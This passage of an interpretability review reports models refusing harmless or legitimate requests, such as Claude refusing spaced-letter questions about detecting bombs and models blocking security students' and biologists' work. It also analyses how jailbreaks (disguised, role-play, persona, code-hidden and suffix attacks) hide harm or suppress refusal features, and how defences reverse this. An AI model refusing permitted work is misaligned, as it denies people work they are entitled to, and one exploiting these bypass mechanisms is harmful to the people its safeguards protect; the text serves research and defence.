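Word order might explain the missing step. The letters come before the verb in this prompt, so Claude could not have combined the two at the letters. But it could still have combined them a few words later, and word order doesn't explain why Claude refused.

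### Changing the verb

If the verb hardly matters, then replacing "make" with "detect" should not change the reply. Claude answers the plain question about detecting a bomb with ordinary safety advice. When the researchers spelled the word with spaces, Claude refused, writing "I do not provide advice about creating explosives or weapons". Nobody had asked it to. (The notes describe this sentence as identical to the refusal of the harmful version, but the two differ by a word.)

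| How the word appears | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | Refusal | Answer |
| Spelled with spaces | Refusal | Refusal |
| Hidden in initials | Partial answer, then refusal | Answer |

Claude refuses the harmless questions only in the spaced version, so that version isn't the midpoint the researchers expected. The results for the harmful requests alone are consistent with a midpoint. Further tests of Claude's replies confirmed that the spacing made it more likely to refuse than the ordinary wording did, although the notes don't include the rates.

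Claude also refused a short question about detecting a bomb, in which only the letters of the last word were spaced out. The question had no instruction to assemble letters or to answer immediately, so neither instruction is needed for the refusal. The verb came before the spaced-out letters, so word order doesn't explain the refusal either.

The prediction was correct, but that doesn't prove that Claude ignored the verb. Suppose Claude refuses when a total is above 5, and the subject, the verb "make" and the spacing each add 3. The plain request to make a bomb scores 6 and the plain question about detecting one scores 3, so Claude refuses only the first. With spaces, the scores are 9 and 6, and Claude refuses both. The verb adds as much as before, but changing it no longer affects the reply. The experiment shows that "make" wasn't necessary for the refusal. The stronger claim, that it played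 almost no part, depends on the graph, which could be incomplete.

### Finding something to refuse

To find out why Claude had mentioned creating weapons, the researchers next built a graph for the word "creating" in its refusal of the harmless question. In the graph, features for the bomb and features for refusing together promoted a verb for something Claude would refuse to do. To test this, the researchers set each of two groups of features to −10 times its original activation and let Claude finish the sentence.

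| Features suppressed | Features for saying "making" | What Claude said it would not advise on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Creating explosives or weapons |
| Saying "bomb" | 1% | Identifying or detecting specific people or groups |
| Assistant refusing | About zero | Bomb detection |

Without the bomb features, Claude was still refusing, so it named something else that it refuses to do. Without the refusal features, it described the question correctly, but the words already written still made the sentence a refusal.

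According to the researchers, once Claude has begun a refusal, it has to name something to refuse. After "I do not provide", the sentence needs an object to be grammatical and sensible, and making a bomb is a more plausible object than detecting one. In the successful attack, the same pressure towards coherence kept Claude complying until the end of its sentence.

Both altered replies mention detection, so Claude probably read the real verb correctly and misdescribed the question only when writing the refusal. Two interventions on one sentence can't establish this firmly, but general damage to the model is unlikely to make its description of the question more accurate.

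A similar order may exist within a model's layers, before it writes anything. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set has one prompt that asks for something the model can't know, one that asks for something unsafe, and an answerable counterpart to each. In six versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were most alike between a quarter and halfway through the layers, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. Signals specific to one kind emerged mainly in the upper layers. Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then works out why. The similarity alone doesn't show that the model has committed to refusing, since the shared direction could represent something weaker, such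 as a problem with the request.

Training data may lead models to refuse first and find reasons later. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on ordinary instructions plus 256 harmful requests with refusals, and varied only how the refusals were written. When every refusal opened with a stock statement such as an apology, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest. Moving the statement to the end raised this to 60%, and removing it to leave only the explanation raised it to 71%. When the explanation also named what was wrong with the particular request, the model answered 80%. In every version, it complied with at most 6% of plainly harmful requests. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. Kim and Kim conclude that stock openings teach a model to rely on superficial cues.

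### Where the tracing stopped

None of this explains why Claude began to refuse. One bomb feature promotes several harmful-request features, but it can't be the cause by itself, because it is more active on the plain question about detecting a bomb, which Claude answers. When the researchers set it aside and traced back from the earliest harmful-request features, they mostly reached error nodes, where a path ends. They learned from the graph that something was odd about this refusal, but not what caused it.

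They guess that a spelled-out word looks like attacks that Claude learned to refuse in training. They didn't find a feature for obscured text that was active on such attacks and fed the harmful-request features, which would have been direct evidence, though it might be hidden in the error nodes. An easy test would be to space out the letters of an innocent word, such as "cake", and ask for a recipe. A refusal would mean that the spacing alone is enough to trigger one, while an answer would mean that a dangerous subject is needed as well. The notes don't report such a test.

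Results from other models make the guess more plausible. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes unnecessary refusals to harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, for instance because they set up a role-play. One model with 8 billion parameters refused such prompts 17.5% of the time. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a harm detector trained on plain requests fired on 78% of harmless prompts placed inside a jailbreak template. After the researchers added similar examples to its training data, it fired on none of them and still caught every harmful request. Because the researchers built this detector, the result isn't evidence about a model's own features, but it does show how easily a detector can respond to a prompt's form instead of its content when the training examples never separate the two.

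Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested the effect of training more directly. They took harmful training requests and removed only the harmful part. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally. They then took a Llama 3 model whose refusals had mostly been removed and trained it on the original harmful requests, paired with refusals, and on ordinary harmless examples. After training, the model refused 71.4% of the cleaned-up requests, up from 3.6%. It refused 45.4% of loose paraphrases, which shared less with the training requests.

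Whatever regularly accompanies harm in the training data can become a cause of refusal. This could have happened with spaced-out letters if Claude saw them mainly in attacks. The effect is probably smaller in a commercial model than the numbers suggest, since such a model presumably trains on a much wider range of harmless requests. Xue and colleagues found that a model trained on about 22,000 general examples refused 95.75% of school mathematics problems. When they instead used 248 harmless examples built from the cleaned-up requests, the model refused only 0.99%, but its resistance to harmful requests was somewhat weaker.

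### Correct refusals and right reasons

A refusal is correct if the model should have declined the request, and it is given for the right reason if what makes the request harmful also caused the refusal. Claude correctly refused to explain how to make a bomb when the word "bomb" was spelled out, but apparently for the wrong reason, because it refused a harmless version of the request just as readily.

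A benchmark of only harmful prompts would score this refusal as a success. But for the same request, Claude was stricter than usual with spaced letters and more lenient than usual with initials, so the fault matters for safety as well as convenience.

A model can also refuse a harmless request without representing it as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last template token. Activations at the request token reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the template token reflect whether the model will refuse. For some harmless requests, the activations at the request token indicate that the request is harmless, but those at the template token still indicate a refusal.

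The paper's main causal test is less clear. The researchers added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The two directions clearly have different effects. But "No" is also a typical refusal word, so the refusal direction might make it more likely whatever the model judges, and the test can't show that the judgment stayed the same.

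The distinction affects how developers might fix the problem. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* proposes using the model's own representation of harmfulness to catch unnecessary refusals. This works only if that representation is right. Claude's spaced-letter refusals look like a harder case, because features for harmful requests were active in the graph of the first token. But the researchers built that graph for the harmful version, so the graph for the harmless version could differ.

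People doing legitimate work get similar refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts collected from students defending computer networks in a competition. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing attack vocabulary, such as "exploit", and 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suspect that these statements resemble the false claims attackers make, an explanation close to Anthropic's guess about spaced letters.

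Students may have mentioned permission more often when the task was sensitive. To check, the researchers reworded the prompts to leave out any mention of permission, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Their description suggests that they reworded only prompts the models had refused. If so, some of the fall could be chance, since a model that varies its replies would answer some refused prompts on a second try even if they were unchanged.

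Sometimes a refusal comes from a filter that the provider runs separately from the model. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of a model and agent software on 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard, and most refusals came from such filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. Nearly all the combinations refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio takes this as a sign that surface wording triggers both, but differences in general strictness would produce the same correlation.

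The same division appears in Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refuse unnecessarily on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But it expects the separate cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless uses. An attribution graph of the model can't explain those blocks, because they come from the classifiers.

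## How jailbreaks change refusal features across many prompts

The hidden-word jailbreak worked at first because Claude wrote the word "bomb" before it had represented the request. That explanation comes from one prompt, so researchers have compared features, directions and graphs across sets of prompts to find out whether it applies more widely. These comparisons give less detail about each step but can distinguish a common mechanism from a quirk of one prompt.

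A jailbreak could work in at least three ways. It could hide the harm, so that harm features stay weak and don't activate the refusal features. It could suppress the refusal features even though the harm features are active. Or it could reroute the computation, so that both sets of features are active but influence the reply less than usual.

| What the jailbreak does | Harm features | Refusal features |
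|---|---|---|
| Hides the harm | Weak | Weak |
| Suppresses refusal | Active | Weak |
| Reroutes the computation | Active | Active, but with less influence |

"Weak" here means weaker than on the same request without the attack, so the choice of comparison prompt matters a great deal.

### Disguised requests and plain rewrites

Yeo and colleagues studied harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset, that had wording designed to look harmless. About 70% of these disguised requests succeeded against Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the requests so that the harm was explicit again, then kept only the rewrites that the models refused, which were 38% for Gemma and 42% for Llama. For each pair, they measured how much lower a set of features was on the disguised version:

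$$\frac{A(F;\, \text{plain}) - A(F;\, \text{disguised})}{A(F;\, \text{plain})}$$

They did the same for disguised requests that the models had refused.

| Fall in activation | Gemma, attack succeeded | Gemma, attack failed | Llama, attack succeeded | Llama, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal features | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Harm features | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In both models, refusal features fell about four times as much in successful attacks as in failed ones, partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs. Each successful pair has one request that the model refused and one that it answered, so any features that track refusal should differ between them. The harm features are more informative because they could have stayed the same.

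Llama's harm features kept nearly all their activation, which suggests that the jailbreaks suppressed refusal without hiding much of the harm. Gemma's harm features lost about half their activation in successful attacks, which looks more like the harm was hidden. But they also lost 30% in failed attacks, when Gemma still refused. The drop in Gemma's refusal features was 55 percentage points larger in successful attacks than in failed ones, while the drop in its harm features was only 19 points larger.

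Most of the large drop in Gemma's harm features also came from the final template tokens, not the words of the request. Yeo and colleagues suspect that harm features at those tokens affect refusal directly. If so, the drop could be part of how the jailbreak suppresses refusal, and Gemma may have detected the harm earlier in the prompt. The disguised verbs probably hid some of the harm too, so the jailbreak may work in Gemma both by hiding harm and by suppressing refusal.

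The same kind of attack may therefore work differently in different models. However, some of the contrast between Gemma and Llama could arise because their SAEs differed in type and dictionary size, and because each model's results cover only the rewrites it refused.

The rewrites also changed more than the disguise. For example, a request for a tool to collect videos for data analysis became a request for a tool for unauthorized collection. A model that represents the first request as less harmful has not necessarily been deceived. The models also answered most of the rewrites, so the disguise may not explain why many of the original attacks succeeded.

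In a separate test, appending text that framed a harmful request as fiction or satire also weakened the refusal features. The effect was larger in Gemma than in Llama.

### Losing the signal between request and reply

Role-play jailbreaks allow a cleaner comparison because the attacker can place the original request, word for word, inside a story or a persona. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They computed the difference of means between the two groups with and without the role-play, then measured how much of the original difference remained:

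$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

Here $r$ is the difference between harmful and harmless requests without the role-play, and $\delta$ is the difference with it. If $r$ were $(0, 4)$ and $\delta$ were $(3, 1)$, the score would be $4/16 = 0.25$. The model would still distinguish the two kinds of request, but only a quarter of the original difference would remain in its original direction.

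The researchers tested four role-play templates on three model families. In successful attacks, the difference stayed strong at the words of the request but weakened and changed direction at the template tokens that open the reply. Where they could compare the two outcomes, the remaining signal at those tokens was weaker when the model stopped refusing than when it still refused. This is more consistent with the attacks suppressing refusal than with their hiding the harm. It also makes suppression more plausible for Gemma, where the harm features fell mostly at the same kind of token.

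Restoring the lost activation difference at the start of the reply brought refusals back, so activations there can control whether the model refuses, though the edit may partly act as an ordinary refusal direction. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the persona, scenario and closing instructions in every combination. A part that did little by itself could have a large effect when the others were present, so testing the parts of a jailbreak separately may miss what makes it work.

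Other attacks leave different patterns. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared successful jailbreaks of three types:

| Attack | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Request reworded by another model | Suppressed | Active |
| Request hidden in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

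The persona attack matches suppressed refusal, and the code attack matches hidden harm. The reworded requests match neither, because the models complied even though the refusal direction was active. This result contradicts the paper's own summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Rerouting could explain it, or the refusal direction may represent something slightly different from refusal on these prompts.

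While the models wrote their harmful replies, the harmfulness signal returned strongly for the persona and reworded attacks and moderately for the code attack. This resembles Claude's late recognition of the hidden word. But the researchers measured each type of attack at the reply token where the signal was strongest, which makes a recovery easier to find.

Some attacks may work in a fourth way, by strengthening the tendency to answer while leaving refusal intact. *JailbreakScope* examined two attention heads in Llama-2-7B, one that promotes refusal and one that promotes answering. On prompts with an optimized suffix, the refusal head was as active as on ordinary harmful requests, but the answering head's score rose from −0.02 to 0.98, where 1 is its level on safe prompts. Prompts from GPTFuzz, which evolves jailbreak templates automatically, had almost the opposite effect, reducing the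 refusal head to 28% of its usual level but raising the answering head's score only to 0.07. *JailbreakScope* concludes that every attack suppresses refusal components, but its figures for the optimized suffix in this model don't support that.

### Testing for rerouting with attribution graphs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) looked for rerouting in Llama-2-7B-chat. They trained transcoders with 4,096 features per layer and built graphs for 30 pairs of prompts, each with a harmless prompt and an attack. The graphs covered the first six of the model's 32 layers. Four of the 30 attacks succeeded.

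The researchers compared each pair of graphs in four ways. For the measure of rerouting, they took the 20 strongest paths in the harmless graph and calculated how much each one changed:

$$R(p) = \frac{\lvert W(p;\, \text{attack}) - W(p;\, \text{harmless}) \rvert}{W(p;\, \text{harmless})}$$

The weight $W(p)$ of a path is the product of its edge weights, so small changes can compound quickly. If each of three edges lost half its strength, the path would lose 87.5% of its weight.

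| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph deviation | Share of features with no match in the other graph | 0.210 | 0.264 |
| Safety suppression | Number of features that lose more than half their activation | −0.127 | 0.503 |
| Attack emergence | Number of features that appear only under attack | 0.163 | 0.389 |
| Path rerouting | Average change in the strongest paths | 0.461 | 0.010 |

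Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route around safety mechanisms instead of switching them off. The study doesn't support so strong a conclusion.

#### Four successes

With only four successes, the correlation depends heavily on each one. The researchers generated only ten tokens of each reply. The reply with the highest rerouting score began by describing the model as responsible and ethical, although according to the paper, longer versions went on to give technical content. If that reply were counted as a failure, the published averages imply that the correlation would fall to about 0.32 and the p-value rise to about 0.09.

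Testing four measures also makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. A simple correction multiplies the p-value by four, giving 0.04, so the result is still narrowly significant. The published confidence intervals for graph deviation (0.010 to 0.483) and safety suppression (−0.227 to −0.003) exclude zero, although the paper says that only the rerouting measure's interval does. Neither of these two measures has a p-value near significance, so the intervals are probably unreliable with so few successes.

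The result also depends on which layers the graphs include. When Wagle and colleagues extended the graphs to the first 16 layers, the correlation fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258). The rerouting scores for the same prompts were almost uncorrelated between the two analyses (−0.059). They blame poor transcoders in the added layers, but the two worst transcoders, which captured only 21% and 44% of the variance in their layers, were already in the original analysis.

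#### Harmless prompts on different topics

The choice of comparison prompts is a larger problem. One pair compares a question about photosynthesis with an instruction to ignore the model's training. In another, the harmless prompt is about cooking, while the attack starts with cooking and moves to explosives. The paths could change because of the new subject, the attack or both. A third prompt with a plain request for the harmful information would have helped separate these effects. It would also have shown whether Llama normally refuses the four requests it answered. One of them, about rocket propellants, could be an ordinary engineering question.

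The same choice makes the null result for safety suppression almost uninformative. Refusal features should be inactive on a cooking question, so an attack can't suppress them relative to that question. The suppression count was zero in 23 of the 30 pairs.

The best evidence for rerouting comes from 11 attacks that tried to lead the model from a harmless subject to a harmful one. The four that succeeded had rerouting scores of at least 0.88, and the seven that failed had scores of at most 0.67. If the scores were unrelated to success, the four successes would have the four highest scores only once in 330 times. However, the researchers added one of the successes to this group after their automatic classification had left it out, and they chose the dividing line after seeing the scores.

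Even if the pattern is real, these graphs can't show how a jailbreak bypasses refusal. Their edges connect features only at the same token position, so they leave out the information that attention moves between positions. They also cover only early layers, while the refusal direction usually emerges in the middle layers. The score may measure how differently the model processes two prompts before it computes whether to refuse.

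#### The 500-pair appendix

An appendix repeats the analysis on 500 more pairs, including 42 successful attacks. The rerouting score was exactly zero for every pair, so this was not the much better test it should have been. The two prompts in each pair were on unrelated topics, such as polar bears and hacking, so their graphs had almost no features in common. The researchers calculated rerouting only for paths that appeared in both graphs and recorded zero when there were none. If they had given a missing path a weight of zero, the formula would have counted it as a change of 100%.

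Wagle and colleagues correctly describe this as a limit of their measure, not as evidence against rerouting. But it also means the larger dataset neither confirms nor refutes the original correlation. The other measures changed too much to settle this, with the average number of suppressed features, for example, rising from 2.8 to 714.

#### Ablating the new features

The researchers also tried to stop the four successful attacks. In each one, they ablated the three features that had gained the most activation relative to the harmless prompt. None of the ablations restored refusal. (The paper's abstract nevertheless says that targeted interventions improved the model's robustness.)

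Wagle and colleagues suggest that the attacks act through many redundant features. That may be true, but the ablations would also have failed if the three ablated features had nothing to do with the attacks. Those features accounted for only about 15% of the activation that the attacks added, and the researchers chose them by activation, which is a poor guide to causal effect.

### Groups of neurons behind harmful medical advice

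In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found components with much larger effects by comparing many versions of one jailbreak. Their system, from the research organization Transluce and Stanford University, automatically groups and describes the nodes of attribution graphs, work that researchers have mostly done by hand. The graphs in this study used individual MLP neurons instead of SAE features, but the method can work with either.

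For each neuron, ADAG calculates which words in the prompt contributed to its activation and which next tokens it promoted. It groups neurons only if they are similar in both respects. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 get a combined score of 0.18, not the average of 0.5. Language models then describe each group and check the description by simulation, as in *Safe-SAIL*. On a known circuit for state capitals, the automatic descriptions predicted inputs about as well as a human expert's descriptions did, and they predicted outputs better.

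Arora and colleagues applied ADAG to a prompt in which an impatient user asks Llama-3.1-8B about leftover pills. The model sometimes gives dangerous advice. The prompt isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense, because the user doesn't ask for anything harmful and a safe reply need not be a refusal. An earlier study had created more than 150 variants of the prompt, with success rates from 0% to 88.5%. Arora and colleagues traced all of them, sorted the neurons into 20 groups, and changed one group at a time on the original prompt, generating 50 replies for each setting. Without any change, 28% of the replies contained harmful advice.

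| Automatic label, shortened | Neurons | Harmful advice, group switched off | Harmful advice, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting to safety | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Insult leading to an introduction | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Deflecting for medication safety | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Framing unsafe advice | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behaved as their labels suggest. The safety group responds to the word "pills", and switching it off made harmful advice about three times as common. The second group responds to a word that the user applies to the model's earlier advice, and doubling it had a similar effect. Across the variants, the success rate correlated at −0.70 with the first group's contribution and at 0.71 with the second group's. The correlations and interventions agree, which is convincing evidence that both groups are causes of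 the model's behavior on this family of prompts.

Switching off the group labelled as deflecting for medication safety ended the harmful advice. This result conflicts with both the group's label and its correlation with success, which was −0.57. The group for medication reminders showed the same conflict, and Arora and colleagues suspect that this group supports following instructions in general. Switching off the group labelled as framing unsafe advice doubled the rate of harmful advice.

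Incoherent replies account for little of this. The share of incoherent replies rose from 5% to 21% when the first group was switched off and to 13% when the second group was doubled, but most replies remained coherent. No reply was incoherent when either of the groups that ended the harmful advice was switched off.

The results suggest that some wordings weaken a safe response while others strengthen the tendency to answer. They don't show that the model failed to recognize the danger, since the safety group of neurons responded directly to the pills. All the variants came from one prompt, and the researchers changed the neuron groups only on the original version, so the same neurons may not matter in other jailbreaks.

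### Reversing an attack's effect on SAE features

If an attack works by changing certain features, reversing those changes should make the model refuse again. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, tested this with a defence called CC-Delta. They compared SAE features on the words of a harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. They selected the features that changed consistently, then steered them back by the average change while the model ran.

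Steering the selected features improved safety in four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The researchers selected the features using five attacks that leave the request intact, but the steering also worked against attacks that reword the request, including one that adapted to each model. Features that only reflected the text of the five attack templates would be unlikely to transfer so well.

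The result is good evidence that the selected features matter as a group. It says less about any one of them, because effective steering often required tens or hundreds of features. The edit also reduces to adding one fixed vector:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\, d_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected features, $\Delta_i$ is the average change needed to reverse the attack's effect on feature $i$, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The combined result would look the same whether a few features caused most of the effect or many each contributed a little.

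Choosing the right features still mattered. When Assogba and colleagues removed both the word matching and the statistical selection, Llama-3.1-8B became safe but much less useful. The safety score alone would have been misleading, because a model that can no longer answer properly also gives harmful advice less often. With the full method, the models often kept most of their general knowledge and fluency, but they became worse at following instructions as they became safer.

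That drawback suggests that jailbreaks change some of the features that models use to follow ordinary instructions. It also shows that a model represents the words of a request differently inside a jailbreak, even though Chowdhury and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests remain distinguishable there. Both can be true if the attack changes other features but leaves the harm signal in place.

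## How faithful the features and graphs are to the model

Layers and attention heads are parts of a language model, but features are not. Researchers get features by training a second network to imitate the first, so an account of refusal in terms of features can only be as good as the imitation. Asking whether it is faithful to the model means asking four separate questions:

| Question | How researchers check |
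|---|---|
| Reconstruction: does the dictionary reproduce the model's activations? | Compare the real activations with the rebuilt ones |
| Output: does the model give the same output when it runs on the rebuilt activations? | Compare the next tokens or the prediction loss |
| Mechanism: does the copy reach that output by the same steps? | Make the same change in both and compare the effects |
| Summary: does the published description match the graph? | Test the labels on new prompts, and otherwise use judgment |

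A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct an activation accurately and still lose the part that causes refusal. Suppose an activation is $(100, 1)$ and only the second coordinate determines whether the model refuses. A dictionary that reconstructs it as $(100, 0)$ captures 99.99% of its squared length, but the model no longer refuses when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

A model and its copy can also produce identical outputs through different mechanisms. For example, the model might refuse requests that mention both bleach and ammonia, while the copy refuses any request that mentions ammonia. If every test prompt that mentions ammonia also mentions bleach, the two will always agree, and only a request that mentions ammonia alone will reveal the difference. Finally, a graph can trace the right steps and still mislead readers if a feature is mislabeled, as with the "making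 bombs" feature that responded to emoji.

When He et al. let about 160 features be active at a time in their Qwen3 SAEs instead of 80, the variance explained barely changed, but the model's predictions generally came closer to normal. Ameisen et al. point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's, and so could fail on unusual inputs, which include many jailbreaks.

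### Training data and the refusal direction

The refusal direction is a useful test for an SAE because researchers found it without one and know that it affects behavior. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare two SAEs for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. Both had 32,768 features and took activations from the same middle layer. They differed only in their training text, which was the Pile (mostly web text) for one and a large collection of chatbot conversations for the other.

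On standard measures, the two SAEs looked fairly similar:

| Measured on chat text | Trained on conversations | Trained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 81.2% | 75.4% |
| Prediction loss recovered | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Active features per token | 57 | 75 |

The researchers then asked how many features each SAE needed to rebuild the refusal direction $r$. They ranked the features by how much their average activation differed between harmful and harmless instructions, took the top $k$, and found the combination of decoder vectors that came closest to $r$:

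$$E_k = \min_{c_1,\dots,c_k} \frac{\lVert r - \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\, d_i \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A single feature from the SAE trained on conversations gave a smaller error than 32 features from the SAE trained on the Pile. That single feature is active on the template tokens after a harmful request, just before the model refuses. The Pile SAE's top features were harder to connect with refusal. One was often active at the end of an assistant's reply, and another on line breaks in chemistry texts.

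Kissane and colleagues compared an SAE trained on conversations with one trained on the Pile. They took the feature from each that best matched the refusal direction and removed that feature's direction from the model on 100 harmful instructions. Removing the conversation feature reduced refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself, while removing the Pile feature was less effective. They measured only refusals and checked only some of the replies to make sure the model still worked.

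The best-matching Pile feature seems to represent harm in general, since it is often active on words for dangerous things. The researchers attribute this to web text containing many mentions of harm but few harmful instructions, which makes an SAE of this size unlikely to learn a separate feature for the instructions. If they are right, whether a study finds a clean refusal feature or only a general harm feature depends partly on its dictionary's training data. This matters for Yeo and colleagues' division between harm and refusal features in Gemma, because the Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on pretraining data.

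Kissane and colleagues also found that training on chat text mattered more than training on the chat model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. The Qwen3 dictionaries from He and colleagues have the less favorable combination, because they were trained on the chat models' activations on educational web pages. However, Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE of an older type for each combination, all on one small model, so the ranking may not hold for current dictionaries.

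Their earlier post, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), reports better results from reusing dictionaries. In Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, replacing the chat model's middle-layer activations with reconstructions from an SAE trained on the base model raised the prediction loss about as little as using the chat model's own SAE. The first version of Gemma 2B was an exception, apparently because chat training had changed its weights more than usual. The researchers left out the begin-of-text token and a few others with extremely large activations, which the SAEs could not reconstruct.

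The post measured transfer mainly on web text, and both kinds of SAE did worse on instructions and replies. An SAE could also do well on average loss, the measure used for transfer, and still handle refusal badly. The conversation and Pile SAEs differed by about one percentage point in recovered loss, yet one needed more than 32 times as many features as the other to describe the refusal direction.

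Adapting a base model's SAE to the chat model takes fairly little data. Kissane and colleagues continued training the Mistral base SAE on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens of web text. It then reconstructed chat-model activations about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. They didn't check whether the adapted SAE's features were as easy to interpret. The natural next step for studying refusal would be to repeat the experiment with conversations.

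### Split features and random seeds

A larger dictionary may divide one concept into several narrower features, rather than simply listing the model's concepts more accurately. Researchers call this feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew.

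A broad feature can also fail to activate on inputs that a narrower feature covers. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities that excludes New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. A general feature for harmful requests could have similar gaps. If it were inactive on a request about fraud because a separate fraud feature was active instead, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had failed to detect the harm.

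The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs for one part of Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features when they differed only in those weights. It reports the same problem in three models, although some types of SAE were more stable than others.

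Two dictionaries could divide the same information differently and both reconstruct the activations well, so a low overlap doesn't make either one useless. But it does mean the 110 features Prakash and colleagues selected in Llama, for example, are not a count of Llama's own parts. A finding about one feature would be more convincing if something similar appeared in a second dictionary trained with a different seed. Several groups have proposed SAEs that learn broad and narrow features together, which might reduce feature splitting.

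### Opposite results on disguised requests

A dictionary could also prove useful for classifying prompts. Raw activations contain many accidental patterns, so a classifier that uses a few meaningful features might work better on unfamiliar prompts than one that uses the full activations. Two tests of this idea on disguised harmful requests seem to contradict each other.

Yeo and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests from WildJailbreak. One used the full residual stream at the best-performing layer, and the other used only the few refusal features the researchers had already identified in each model. On new requests, including disguised ones that the model had answered, the classifiers using refusal features had an average accuracy of 0.86 for Gemma and 0.75 for Llama, compared with 0.68 and 0.51 for those using the full residual stream.

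In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the opposite ranking. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on kinds of jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Simple classifiers on raw activations performed nearly perfectly, while classifiers on SAE features did worse. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research.

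The two studies use opposite definitions of a correct answer for disguised harmful requests. Smith and colleagues wanted a classifier to recognize these requests as harmful, while Yeo and colleagues counted "harmless" as correct. They reasoned that the model had answered the requests, so a classifier that picks up the refusal signal should group them with the harmless ones.

| Accuracy as Yeo and colleagues scored it | Gemma, plain | Gemma, disguised | Llama, plain | Llama, disguised |
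|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Random features | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The random features for Gemma show how the scoring works. They produced a classifier that called every request harmless, so it was scored wrong on every plainly harmful request and right on every disguised one.

The result reverses when the same classifiers are scored on whether they detect harm. For Llama, the classifier based on raw activations labeled 97% of the disguised requests harmful, while the one based on refusal features labeled 34% harmful. For Gemma, the figures are 48% and 15%. With this scoring, average accuracy would be about 0.97 for raw activations and 0.59 for refusal features in Llama, and 0.67 and 0.52 in Gemma.

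Every request in the test was harmful, so a classifier that always answered "harmful" would get a perfect score, and the one using Llama's random features came close to doing that. The new scores therefore don't show that the raw classifiers were good at detecting harm. Testing that would also require disguised harmless requests. Gemma's 48% is also far below the nearly perfect performance that Smith and colleagues report. Their training data included other jailbreaks, which may have helped, whereas Yeo and colleagues trained their classifiers only on plain requests.

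The two results are compatible. Refusal features indicate whether the model will refuse, and raw activations can still show that a request is harmful after a jailbreak has weakened the refusal signal. Chowdhury and colleagues found much the same separation between refusal and harmfulness in role-play jailbreaks without using an SAE.

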